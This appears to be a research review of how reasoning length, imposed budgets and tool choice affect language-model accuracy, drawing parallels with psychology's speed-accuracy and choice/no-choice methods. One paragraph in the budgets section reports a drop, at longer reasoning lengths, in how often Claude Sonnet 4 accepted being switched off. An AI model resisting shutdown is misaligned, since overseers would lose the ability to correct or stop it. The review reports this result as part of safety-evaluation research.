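They then took 80 wrong answers by DeepSeek-R1, cut the reasoning off at the end of the last abandoned approach, and had the model continue from there eight times. It reached the right answer 10% of the time, compared with 24% when they first deleted the abandoned approach. For GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the same edit to 160 wrong answers raised the rate from 17% to 27%. An abandoned approach therefore lengthens the reasoning and also makes the rest of it worse. These results probably exaggerate the effect, because every edited attempt had failed, and a typical abandoned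 approach may do less damage.

In another test, Feng and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem and submitted only the shortest, which raised accuracy for most models. This confirms only that short answers are right more often, although they count it as causal evidence. Choosing among finished answers doesn't change any of them, and we would also expect short answers to be right more often if getting stuck caused both the length and the errors.

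He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, looked at which questions show a link between answer length and accuracy. They collected 64 answers to each question from three small Qwen3 models and grouped the questions by how often the model got them right: up to 25% of the time, 25–75%, or more than 75%. They measured the length of each answer relative to the model's correct answers to the same question. In the middle group, which they call partially solvable, accuracy was highest near the average length of a correct answer and lower for shorter and longer answers. Length made little difference in the easy and hard groups. Three models from other families showed broadly similar patterns, though more clearly in some than in others.

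Much of the contrast between groups is a matter of arithmetic, because a model that always gets a question right cannot be more accurate at one length than at another. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, Qwen3-8B answered 94% of its "easy" questions correctly all 64 times. The partially solvable groups were also small, with between 20 and 82 questions depending on the model and the benchmark.

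The peak in the middle doesn't establish that each question has a best length, which is what the theories of reasoning length predict. He and colleagues lined up all the questions on the length of their correct answers before combining them, which can create a peak that no single question has. Suppose that wrong answers run long on half of the questions and short on the other half. Wrong answers will then be common at both ends of the combined curve and rare in the middle, so the curve will peak there even though accuracy on each question only rises or only falls with length.

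The training method of He and colleagues takes 16 answers to a question and checks whether the shorter or the longer half is more accurate. The result is uncertain for any one question. When they repeated the check with a random eight of the 16 answers, the result matched that of the full set only about three-quarters of the time, counting only questions where the full set showed a difference.

### Answers that follow the same plan

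If getting stuck makes attempts both longer and worse, a fairer comparison would use attempts that took the same approach. Wang and Reid (2026) made this comparison with 25 models in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*. They sampled many answers to each question and looked for pairs that followed the same plan but differed in length by a factor of at least 1.5. A judge model read both answers, with the numbers masked, and decided whether the plans matched. On GSM8K, a program first checked that both answers performed the same arithmetic operations in the same structure, while on MATH-500 only the judge checked the match.

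In the raw samples from one model, Qwen3-4B, length and correctness had a correlation of −0.252. The link almost vanished when Wang and Reid compared pairs of answers with the same plan. Across 13 reasoning models from outside DeepSeek's R1-Distill family, the longer answer in a pair was right only 0.5 percentage points less often than the shorter one on MATH-500. We can't use these figures to calculate what fraction of the original link the plan explains, because one is a correlation and the other is a difference in accuracy. Pairing also holds the question fixed, which may account for some of the change.

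Wang and Reid repeated the MATH-500 analysis with a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the accuracy of the longer answer minus that of the shorter one, in percentage points, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Distill models | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
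| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

The R1-Distill models were an exception and did slightly better when they wrote more. Other developers had trained similar models from the same starting point, with the same teacher and recipe, and those models did not improve. Wang and Reid therefore attribute the gain to something peculiar to the models DeepSeek released. Some models without reasoning training also improved on GSM8K. Mistral-7B, for example, gained 7.9 points.

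Wang and Reid's conclusion that their result does not depend on the judge holds for the two groups of reasoning models. For models without reasoning training, changing the judge turned a small gain into a loss, so the result for those models depends on which pairs count as having the same plan. Both judges are language models, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with human judges would be.

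The researchers also had a model label the text that longer answers added, without showing it which answers were correct. The longer answer was more likely to win when the extra text verified a step, but restating and elaborating made no difference. So some extra reasoning may help even though the average effect is near zero. A model may write more because it is checking its work, which helps, or because it is unsure, which goes with errors, and the two could cancel out. Nobody assigned the lengths, so even comparing pairs of answers with the same plan can't settle whether this happens.

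A further experiment supports the idea that content matters more than length. Wang and Reid gave six models short worked solutions to GSM8K problems, cut off before the answer, and padded them with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padding changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. Solutions of similar length that spelled out the reasoning gave accuracy 2 to 25 points higher than the padded ones. In a related experiment, four models read short and long rewrites of their own reasoning, and accuracy was typically 1 to 4 points higher with the long versions. Because these models were reading text they would not have written themselves, the natural pairs are the better guide to ordinary use.

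Holding the plan constant seriously limits a study of strategy choice. A model that reasons longer may discover that its plan is bad and switch to a better one. This could be the main benefit of long reasoning, but same-plan pairs exclude it, along with most of the harm from choosing a bad plan. Wang and Reid's result shows that a model gains or loses little by carrying out a given plan at greater length, but not whether the model chose a good plan or whether a finer plan would have worked better than a coarser one.

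### Length and the consistency of errors

Longer reasoning might also change the kind of mistakes a model makes, even if it makes equally many. Hägele and colleagues measured whether a model that gets a question wrong tends to give the same wrong answer each time. For a multiple-choice question, let $y$ be a list with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for every other. Let $f$ be the model's answer in the same form, and $\bar f$ the average of its answers over many samples. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

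$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-f\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}} .$$

Bias is the consistent part of the error and variance is the part that changes from sample to sample. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. The paper's main charts use a related formula based on the probability the models gave each option, but the paper reports similar results for the different versions.

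Some examples show how the measure behaves on a single question whose correct answer is A:

| The model's answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Always B | 0% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 50% |
| A half the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 67% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% of the time | 90% |

Error-incoherence describes only the make-up of the errors, so a model that is rarely wrong can have a high value. The model in the last row does, even though it gives the same answer nine times out of ten. The two middle rows have the same accuracy but different values because the wrong answers are more spread out in one of them.

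Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA, general-knowledge questions from the benchmark MMLU, questions about safety-related attitudes, and SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes bugs in real software. For SWE-bench, they applied the measure to the individual software tests that each attempt passed or failed. They collected at least 30 samples per task.

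The researchers first sorted questions by average reasoning length. In every setting they tried, errors were less consistent on questions where models reasoned longer. They acknowledge that sorting by length also sorts the questions by difficulty.

To deal with that, they split the samples for each question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were considerably less consistent. They found the same on SWE-bench, where they split attempts by the number of actions. Like Feng and colleagues' comparison, this one holds the question fixed, and it has the same weakness. An attempt that gets stuck will be long and may also end in a more or less arbitrary answer.

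A smaller problem is that each half contains only about 15 samples per question, whereas Hägele and colleagues found that their estimates stabilise at around 30. This makes the estimates rougher, but it affects both halves, so it is unlikely to have produced the gap. Another is that the prompts for multiple-choice questions used ten different sets of example questions. If some examples led a model to reason longer and also pushed it towards different answers, the prompt would explain part of the result.

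By contrast, when Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. They report that natural "overthinking" raises incoherence more than budgets reduce it. They suspect that a larger budget gives a model more opportunity to go back and correct itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how their budget settings work. Whatever the mechanism, the contrast is a strong reason not to treat natural length as a measure of the effect of reasoning longer, because if length itself made errors less consistent, larger budgets should have done so too.

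Another possible explanation for the median split is that the correlation is real but comes from the questions rather than from how models reason. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, but a long one could support almost any of them. The longer half of the samples would then contain a wider range of answers whichever model produced them. In the table above, this would appear as the move from 50% to 67% with no change in accuracy.

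Hägele and colleagues' data don't settle whether the questions are responsible for the rise in error-incoherence. When they sorted GPQA questions by length, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence and the same rise, even though the larger models were more accurate. We would expect this if the questions were responsible. But the rise was steeper in some model families than in others, which a property of the questions alone would not explain. Such a property would not explain the budget result either, since longer arguments should allow more answers regardless of what made them longer. Having unrelated models answer the same questions at randomly assigned lengths would be a much better test.

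Another of their experiments removed the choice of length. They trained very small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, and ran every network for the same number of steps. Error-incoherence rose over the course of the run. So errors can become less consistent over a long process even when the process isn't longer for harder cases. But these networks had learned only to predict the next move and had no separate checking stage, so they are a poor model of a system that can reconsider its answer.

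Hägele and colleagues also compared models of different sizes and found that larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU. The larger models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend was noisy. Results for two other model families were broadly similar, except for Llama 3 on the hardest questions.

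The larger Qwen3 models did not reason for noticeably longer or shorter than the smaller ones. This side result is some evidence against the claim that stronger models choose harder strategies, at least if longer reasoning counts as a harder strategy. However, it comes from a single model family, and models from one developer may share training that leads them to reason for similar lengths regardless of ability.

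## Experiments that set how long a model reasons

Psychologists ran into the problem with natural length long before language models existed. People who hurry make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. An experimenter can plot this trade-off as a curve in two ways. One is to set different deadlines, for example by sounding a tone whenever an answer is late, and compare accuracy under each. The other is to let people answer in their own time, group the answers by speed, and calculate the accuracy of each group. This second curve is called a conditional accuracy function. Lappin and Disch (1972) built one in *The Latency Operating Characteristic* and found that the relation between speed and accuracy stayed the same when they changed how often each stimulus appeared.

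A stable curve can still mislead, because the two curves can slope in opposite directions even when every question is equally hard. Suppose a large bag holds either 60% red chips and 40% blue or the reverse, and a player must say which by drawing chips one at a time. The player stops on reaching five chips of one colour and names that colour. The chance of being right then depends on how many draws it took:

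| Chips drawn before answering | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 88% | 84% | 77% | 69% | 60% |

Slow answers are less accurate because they come from nearly balanced evidence. For example, a player who stops at five chips of one colour takes nine draws only when the split is five to four. But accuracy rises if the experimenter makes the player collect more evidence, from 68% when the player stops at three chips of one colour to 73% at five and 81% at ten.

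The slope of the sorted curve depends on the player's stopping rule. A player who stops when one colour leads by two chips is right 69% of the time, however many draws it takes, so the curve is flat. If the player sometimes guesses without drawing, the fastest answers are the worst and the curve rises. In all three cases, accuracy goes up when the experimenter requires more evidence. Opposite slopes also occur in real experiments with monkeys searching a display for a target. The monkeys choose more accurately when cued to favour accuracy over speed, yet their slower choices are more often wrong.

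*The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) separates two reasons people answer slowly. A harder stimulus gives them poorer evidence, which makes their answers slower and less accurate. An instruction to be accurate makes them require more evidence before they answer, which makes their answers slower but more accurate. A model's natural reasoning length corresponds to the reaction time a person happened to take, and an imposed length corresponds to a deadline set by the experimenter.

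The parallel is limited because each chip brings new information about the bag, while a model that reasons for longer about a fixed question usually receives nothing new and may abandon a correct answer. So we can't assume that making a model reason for longer will raise its accuracy.

### Natural and imposed length on the same tasks

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, measured both kinds of reasoning length on the same tasks. They tested nine reasoning models from the first half of 2025, mostly on tasks they built to make long reasoning go wrong. One task was to count the fruits in a prompt that mentioned an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant statements about things like probabilities. The answer was always two. A second version used snippets of Python code as the distraction. Another task was to predict a student's grade from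 facts such as stress, sleep and hours of study. They also used 200 existing logic-grid puzzles, in which clues determine each person's position and job.

The researchers imposed a length by stating a budget in the prompt, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, and telling the model that it must use all of it. For OpenAI's models, they set the effort to low, medium or high instead. They studied natural length by mentioning no budget, sampling five answers to each question and ranking them by length. They then compared all the shortest answers with all the second-shortest, and so on. They counted a decline only if it passed a minimum size and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The table shows how many of the nine models did worse with longer reasoning.

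| Task | Imposed length | Natural length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with distracting mathematics | 3 | 7 |
| Counting, with distracting code | 3 | 2 |
| Predicting grades, without examples | 4 | 2 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 0 | 9 |

The two methods conflict most on the logic puzzles. When the models chose their own length, longer answers were less accurate in all nine. When the researchers imposed the length, the three Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate with more reasoning, and the other five showed no clear trend. A tester with only the natural data would have concluded that longer reasoning lowers accuracy on these puzzles, when it actually raised accuracy for four of the models.

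Gema and colleagues suggest that models are more prone to overthinking when they allocate their own reasoning, and that a budget may make them more careful. Their transcripts fit a simpler explanation, which is that mistakes lead to longer answers. In the shortest answers, the model worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest it tested one hypothesis after another, particularly when trying to resolve contradictions. These puzzles have consistent solutions, so an unexpected contradiction usually means that the model has already made a mistake. In that case the mistake made the answer longer, as with the stuck attempts in Feng and colleagues' study, and ranking answers to the same question doesn't prevent this.

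When DeepSeek-R1 was given five mathematical distractions and chose its own answer length, its accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. The researchers saw no such fall when they set the length.

Longer imposed reasoning made models do worse on other tasks. On the counting questions with distracting mathematics, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with little reasoning to around 85–90% with a lot, under both methods. With distracting code and imposed length, it fell to about 80%. Sorting can't explain a decline between budgets, because the model answers every question under every budget. The grade predictions suggest how longer reasoning does this. Hours of study correlated at 0.73 with the true grades, more than any other fact the models had. With little reasoning, Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, but with larger budgets its predictions depended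 more on sleep and stress. Adding a few other students and their grades to the prompt removed the problem for most models.

In the grade task, imposing a reasoning length revealed more harm than letting the model choose its own, while in the logic puzzles it revealed less. This difference also rules out a simple correction for data in which the model chooses the length.

In a variant of the counting task that bears more directly on how models choose a method, Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that looked like famous paradoxes. One mentioned a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the paradox and applied its elaborate solution. When the researchers set the reasoning length, adding distractions tended to raise accuracy, most of all for OpenAI's o3, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.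 In this task, the model picks a needlessly hard method because of how the question looks, and the long reasoning follows from that choice.

All of these failures occurred on tasks that were likely to produce them. The same researchers found that accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high as reasoning grew longer. Their results show that extra reasoning can hurt, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

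### Budgets requested and tokens used

A common objection to the study is that its charts plot accuracy against the number of tokens the models actually used. A confused model may both exceed the set length and answer wrongly, so the results would still reflect the model's own behaviour, which the experiment was meant to exclude.

This objection applies fully to the natural-length results but only partly to the imposed-length ones. Each point in the imposed-length charts covers all the answers given under one requested budget, including those that came out much longer or shorter than requested. The tokens used determine only the point's horizontal position. Medical researchers do something similar when they compare patients by the dose they were assigned, whether or not they took it.

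The objection does undermine any interpretation of the slope. Suppose that a model averages 900 tokens and 90% accuracy with a budget of 1,000, and 1,800 tokens and 84% accuracy with a budget of 4,000. Raising the budget lowered accuracy by six points. But we don't know what effect 4,000 tokens of reasoning would have had, because the model never came close to using that many. We also can't say that each extra 150 tokens lowers accuracy by a point, since the extra tokens may have gone mostly to a few questions.

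There are other reasons to be cautious about the imposed lengths. For Claude and the open models, the lowest setting turned reasoning off and told the model to answer directly, so part of each curve compares answering directly with reasoning first. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, for example, improved on the counting task between no reasoning and a little, then levelled off. Telling models to use every token may also lower accuracy in itself. In a third setup, Gema and colleagues gave the same budgets but told models that they didn't have to use them up. Claude models still did worse on the counting tasks with larger budgets, but Opus 4 lost less accuracy on the version with code, and both Claude 4 models lost less on the grade predictions.

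The researchers also asked models about being switched off. As the imposed reasoning length rose, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 it rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it stayed at about 71–72%. Trends on most of their other safety questions were flat or noisy. The researchers examined 15 sets of such questions on many models and picked this one out for its clear pattern, so the Sonnet 4 result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. It is still a good reason to run safety tests at more than one reasoning length, which takes little extra effort.

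Later studies have mostly repeated the natural comparison. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) applied the same five-answer ranking to other benchmarks. Longer answers were less accurate on two of them and more accurate on two others. When the researchers added misleading text to the prompts, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark. The misleading text also made answers longer and less accurate overall, as we'd expect if confusion both lengthens answers and causes errors. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen3-235B was more accurate when it reasoned briefly on both easy and hard problems, whereas Qwen3-32B did better with short reasoning on easy problems and long reasoning on hard ones.

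In budget forcing, an experimenter makes a model continue reasoning when it is about to stop, for example by inserting the word "Wait". *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy first rises with the forced length, then falls as the model becomes unstable and starts repeating itself. The initial rise agrees with Hägele and colleagues' finding that larger budgets raised accuracy. When researchers instead generated many answers and kept those of a given length, accuracy fell as length increased. As in the bag of chips example, the relationship between length and accuracy depends on whether the experimenter or the model sets the length.

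### Does brevity put large models back in front?

If stronger models score lower because they choose to write too much, making them write less should restore their lead. MD Azizul Hakim reports this result in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*. Hakim tested 31 models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their count is a rough measure of its size. On 115 of the problems, small models (up to 10 billion parameters) did better on average than large ones (70 billion or more).

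Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models with different prompts. The ordinary prompt contained little more than the question. The brief prompt asked for an answer of under 50 words on mathematics problems, or a letter and one sentence on multiple-choice questions. Switching from the ordinary prompt to the brief one raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the small models' by 3.1 points. The table shows the small models' lead in percentage points, with a minus sign where the large models were ahead.

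| Benchmark | Problems | Ordinary prompt | Brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| All | 115 | 44.2 | 14.8 |

Hakim concludes that the reversals on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM prove that large models have superior abilities that ordinary prompts hide. This would be the best available evidence that a model's own choices can make it perform worse than a weaker model, so it should be checked carefully.

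The reversals are based on very few problems. A lead of 7.7 points equals one problem out of 13, and a lead of 15.9 points equals fewer than two out of 11.

A more serious flaw is that the study selected 115 problems on which the large models had just done badly. A group chosen for extreme results tends to be less extreme when measured again, because luck helped to make it extreme, an effect called regression to the mean. If a teacher retests the students who failed an exam, their average will rise even if nobody has studied. The large models' scores on these problems should likewise rise after any change.

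The control condition in this experiment does not guard against bad luck in the answers used to select the problems. The study used greedy decoding, in which a model always produces the most likely next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. The control condition reused the prompts from the selection step, so it repeated the bad luck too. Only the new prompts could produce different answers, and a reworded prompt that had nothing to do with length might also have raised the large models' scores.

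A calculation shows how large the effect could be. The methods section describes 11 large models, but the list of models contains only four with at least 70 billion parameters, so this example uses four. If each model had an 80% chance of solving any problem, independently of the others, at least two would fail on 18% of problems, and the models' average accuracy on those problems would be 46%. If a tester selected those problems and let the models try again, average accuracy would return to 80%, a gain of 34 points by chance alone. Hakim's large models gained 26.3 points. Real models tend to fail on the same problems, so chance plays a smaller part than in this example, but it could plausibly account for much of the gain.

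Regression to the mean also predicts the reversals. Large models did better than small ones on 715 of the 1,485 problems and worse on only 115. Without the bad luck, we would expect them to lead on many of the selected problems too. The gaps of about 20 points that remain on the other three benchmarks are therefore more informative. They suggest that something about those problems puts large models at a disadvantage that persists under the brief prompt.

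The choice of models adds to the bias. Hakim acknowledges picking large models partly because they showed stronger signs of overthinking, and calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound. The average gap on the 115 problems was 44.2 points for the selected models and 28.4 points across all 31 models.

### How the answers were marked

Some long answers would also have lost marks, whatever the quality of their reasoning, because the study stopped every answer at 512 tokens and cut them off before they reached a result. This probably explains only a little, because the large models' median answer under the ordinary prompt was 197 tokens.

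A stronger candidate explanation is that the grading program misread some answers. It looked for a letter after a phrase such as "the answer is", or standing alone in the last sentence, and marked the answer wrong if it found neither. The ordinary multiple-choice prompt didn't ask for a letter, but the brief one did. A large model that explained the right answer in words would therefore fail under the ordinary prompt and pass under the brief one. For GSM8K, the search pattern printed in the paper would read "= 1,200" as 1, though the program also had other ways to find the number.

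Hakim checked 200 random answers by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. This is reassuring about the benchmark as a whole but not about the 115 problems, because picking problems that large models appeared to fail would tend to collect the misread answers. At an error rate of 1.5%, about 690 of all 46,035 answers would be misread, and the four largest models gave only 460 answers to the selected problems.

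BoolQ is a rough test of whether much of the improvement on other benchmarks came from telling models what form the answer should take. Its ordinary prompt already told models to answer with only "Yes" or "No", and it was the only benchmark on which the small models' lead did not shrink, which fits that idea. Hakim attributes the result to reading comprehension needing elaboration. But the brief prompt for BoolQ asked for yes or no "and why", in ten words or less, which invited more writing than the ordinary prompt, so the result is little evidence about the effect of brevity.

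The seven models in the experiment are also old. They date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model. One of the four large models, DeepSeek-67B, is listed as a base model, which means it was not trained to follow instructions. It solved between 8% and 35% of the selected problems, depending on the benchmark. Even a sound result for these models would be weak evidence about current ones, which developers train to adjust their reasoning to the task.

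A better experiment would choose the problems on one run and test the prompts on another. Greedy decoding repeats the same output for the same prompt, so the second run would need random sampling or different wording. The experiment should also include a reworded prompt that doesn't mention length, ask for the same answer format in every condition, and allow enough tokens for long answers to finish. If asking for brevity still helped large models more than the neutral rewording did, regression to the mean could not explain the difference.

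An even simpler check would be to give the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems. This would also show whether large models should be brief in general, which matters more for comparing models. Hakim tested the brief prompt only on the 115 selected problems, so the study doesn't settle this. Those problems are 7.7% of the total, so a gain of 26.3 points on them adds only two points to a large model's overall score. If the model scored 2.2 points lower on the other 1,370 problems when prompted to be brief, the benefit would disappear.

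### Missed budgets and changed methods

Even a well-designed experiment can't precisely control how long a model reasons. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the reasoning budget they requested and how long the models reasoned. In the brevity study, the same instruction shortened the large models' answers by 60% and the small models' by 15%. Because the small models' answers shortened so little, we would expect little change in their accuracy whether or not wordiness does harm. This weakens Hakim's argument that both groups should have changed equally in accuracy if wordiness were harmless.

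Telling a model to be brief may also change how it solves a problem. The brief prompt for GSM8K asked for only the essential calculation steps, which could lead a model to skip its checks. For multiple-choice questions, it asked for the letter and then a sentence of explanation. A model that follows this order gives its answer before it writes any reasoning, so the prompt nearly removes visible reasoning. The large models scored 40.2% with the ordinary prompt, 66.5% with the brief prompt, and 61.7% with a third prompt that asked for the answer alone. If length alone explained the multiple-choice results, these models would answer science questions best with almost no working. A problem with the marking seems more likely.

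Experimenters can increase the computation a model uses without lengthening any single line of reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between extending one line of reasoning, sampling several complete answers and combining them, and searching among partial answers. It warns that treating all of these as a single "budget" makes studies hard to compare. For example, beam search keeps several partial answers going and extends the most promising. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, widening this search used more tokens but made DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B much less accurate, and it did not help the other models. Those results don't show whether one longer line of reasoning would have helped.

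Psychologists can separate the effect of time from a change of method by letting people start a task, then signaling at an unpredictable moment that they must answer immediately. People can't choose a quicker method in advance because they don't know when the signal will come. A tester could do the same with a language model by cutting off its reasoning at a random point and asking for an answer. This would show how accuracy changes as the model reasons without a known limit, while an announced budget shows how well the model adapts its method to a limit. However, an interruption can catch a model in the middle of a failed approach, and so understate what it could have done with the same number of tokens if it had known the limit from the start.

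## Experiments that force, forbid or permit a tool or a planning method

Experimenters can control tool use more precisely than reasoning length. A model may not keep to its reasoning budget, but it cannot search without a search tool, and when it has one, the log records every call. Recent studies of tool use follow a design that psychologists developed to study how people choose between arithmetic methods.

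### The choice/no-choice method

Siegler and Lemaire (1997) introduced the choice/no-choice method in *Older and Younger Adults Strategy Choices in Multiplication*, which reports three experiments on 20- and 70-year-olds. Participants multiplied multi-digit numbers in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. They chose how to calculate in one condition and had to use an assigned approach in the others. In *Applying the choice/no‐choice methodology*, Lemaire and Lecacheur used the method with children who spelled words with or without a dictionary.

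Luwel and Verschaffel (2008), in *Analysing Strategy Use in Terms of the Four Parameters of Strategic Competence*, point out that selection effects can come from the people as well as from the difficulty of the problems. A method that the most able people prefer will look better than it is. Forcing everyone to use every method on every problem removes both distortions. The preferences of able people don't matter when a tester studies one model at a time, but the same effect matters when someone pools many models to compare agents that search with agents that don't.

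According to Luwel and Verschaffel, the method measures four things. The free-choice condition shows which strategies a person uses and how often. The forced conditions show how well the person carries out each strategy, which for a model is its execution competence. Comparing the conditions shows whether the person tends to pick the strategy that works best for them on each problem. Luwel and Verschaffel add that people can select a strategy without being aware of it, so the method doesn't depend on conscious choice. That makes it easier to apply to language models.

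The method also gives a cleaner way to split a score. With $w_k$ again the share of tasks on which the model picks strategy $k$, and $r_k$ its forced success rate, the free-choice score is

$$S = \sum_k w_k \, r_k + F .$$

The sum is the score from assigning strategies to tasks at random in the usual proportions. The fit, $F$, is the rest of the score, such as the 2.4 points Model B gained by saving its fine plans for hard tasks. $F$ also includes the effect of any difference in how the model carries out a strategy when forced and when free, so calling it "fit" assumes that forcing changes only which strategy the model uses.

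Siegler and Lemaire's participants chose well. The best predictor of how often they picked a method for a problem was its speed and accuracy relative to the other methods, though features of the problem had some further influence. Participants also performed better when they could choose their method. These results held for both age groups.

### Mental and written division

Children sometimes choose less well. Fagginger Auer (2016), in *Solving multiplication and division problems*, tested 162 Dutch eleven- and twelve-year-olds on eight division problems, such as 308 ÷ 14. At first the children could choose between mental and written calculation. They then solved two similar sets, one without writing anything down and one with written working for every problem.

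| | Share of problems when free | Accuracy when free | Accuracy when forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental calculation | 29% | 60% | 53% |
| Written calculation | 71% | 66% | 66% |

Writing appears to be worth 6 points when children choose their method freely, but 13 when the method is forced. With free choice, mental calculation looked better than it was because children tended to use it where it was likely to work.

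When the children could choose their method, they scored about 64% overall. The forced rates imply that they would have scored 62% if they had used mental calculation on a random 29% of the problems, so $F$ is about two points. Their choices were better than random, but having a choice gained them almost nothing, because they would have scored 66% by writing out every calculation, in an average of 52 seconds per problem instead of about 50.

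In Fagginger Auer's experiment, children above and below the national median in mathematics chose mental calculation, the riskier method, at similar rates. Requiring them to calculate mentally instead of on paper lowered accuracy from 56% to 36% in the weaker group and from 74% to 68% in the stronger group.

Hickendorff (2011), in *Explanatory latent variable modeling of mathematical ability in primary school*, reports that Dutch pupils did much worse on complex division in 2004 than in 1997. Their choice of strategy may have contributed to the decline, since fewer pupils wrote down their working. Accuracy also fell within each strategy. The first change corresponds to the choice term of Kitagawa's decomposition and the second to the competence term. Hickendorff warns that selection effects may distort this split because pupils chose their own strategies.

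Hickendorff let 362 pupils choose between mental and written calculation, then gave them matching problems on which they had to write. Pupils who had chosen mental calculation on a problem did better on the matching one. Hickendorff left out a condition that forced mental calculation, which might have frustrated many pupils. The experiment therefore can't show which pupils could have written less without doing worse.

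### Does forcing a strategy change it?

The method works only if people carry out a forced strategy as they would a chosen one. Fagginger Auer's data provide a partial check. Children got 66% of problems right when they chose to write, and 68% of matching problems right when they were forced to. They were also slightly faster when forced, taking 54 seconds instead of 59. But every child did the free-choice set first, so practice could explain the difference. This problem doesn't arise with language models, since each attempt can start afresh.

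Mental calculation changed more. Children used a standard step-by-step procedure in 15% of their mental solutions when they were free to choose how to calculate, and in 26% when they were forced to calculate mentally. This doesn't necessarily mean that forcing disrupted them, because the forced condition included problems they would normally have written out, and some children probably tried to do the written procedure in their heads. The method should average over all problems, but that average includes uses of a strategy that would rarely occur in practice.

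A 2009 review, *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use*, assessed the first decade of studies, and later researchers have taken up several of its criticisms. One is that the strategies may be defined too broadly. Fagginger Auer's "written calculation" covers five kinds of solution, so children forced to use it could still choose among the five. The review also cites research on whether switching between strategies itself lowers performance. Such an effect would lower scores only in the free-choice condition, and a tester could mistake it for poor fit.

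Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues (2018), in *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, note that an experimenter can run only a few forced conditions, so participants usually choose from a short list that may leave out the best strategy for a problem. Some researchers offer a longer list, which shows people's choices more fully but makes it harder to measure how well they carry out every strategy.

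Results on single problems are also unreliable. Fagginger Auer called a choice good if the child picked the method that had worked on other versions of the problem, or the faster method if both had worked. Excluding problems that the child got wrong both ways, 62% of choices were good, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. But a child who solves 47 ÷ 2 on paper and gets 67 ÷ 2 wrong mentally may just have slipped, so some "bad" choices were probably sensible. Studies of language models have the same weakness when they judge each choice by a single attempt.

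### Seven models with and without web search

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, ran the equivalent experiment on seven models. In one of their tests, the models described 500 people, places and other things that users had mentioned in real chat logs. The researchers ran each model without a search tool, with a search required for every question, and with a free choice of whether to search. Another language model split each answer into separate claims, checked them, and scored the answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 1. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the score each model would get by making the same number of searches as in the free-choice run, but on randomly chosen questions.

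| | Never searches | Always searches | Free choice | Share searched when free | Same share, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.85 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 95% | 0.81 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.78 |
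| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.70 |

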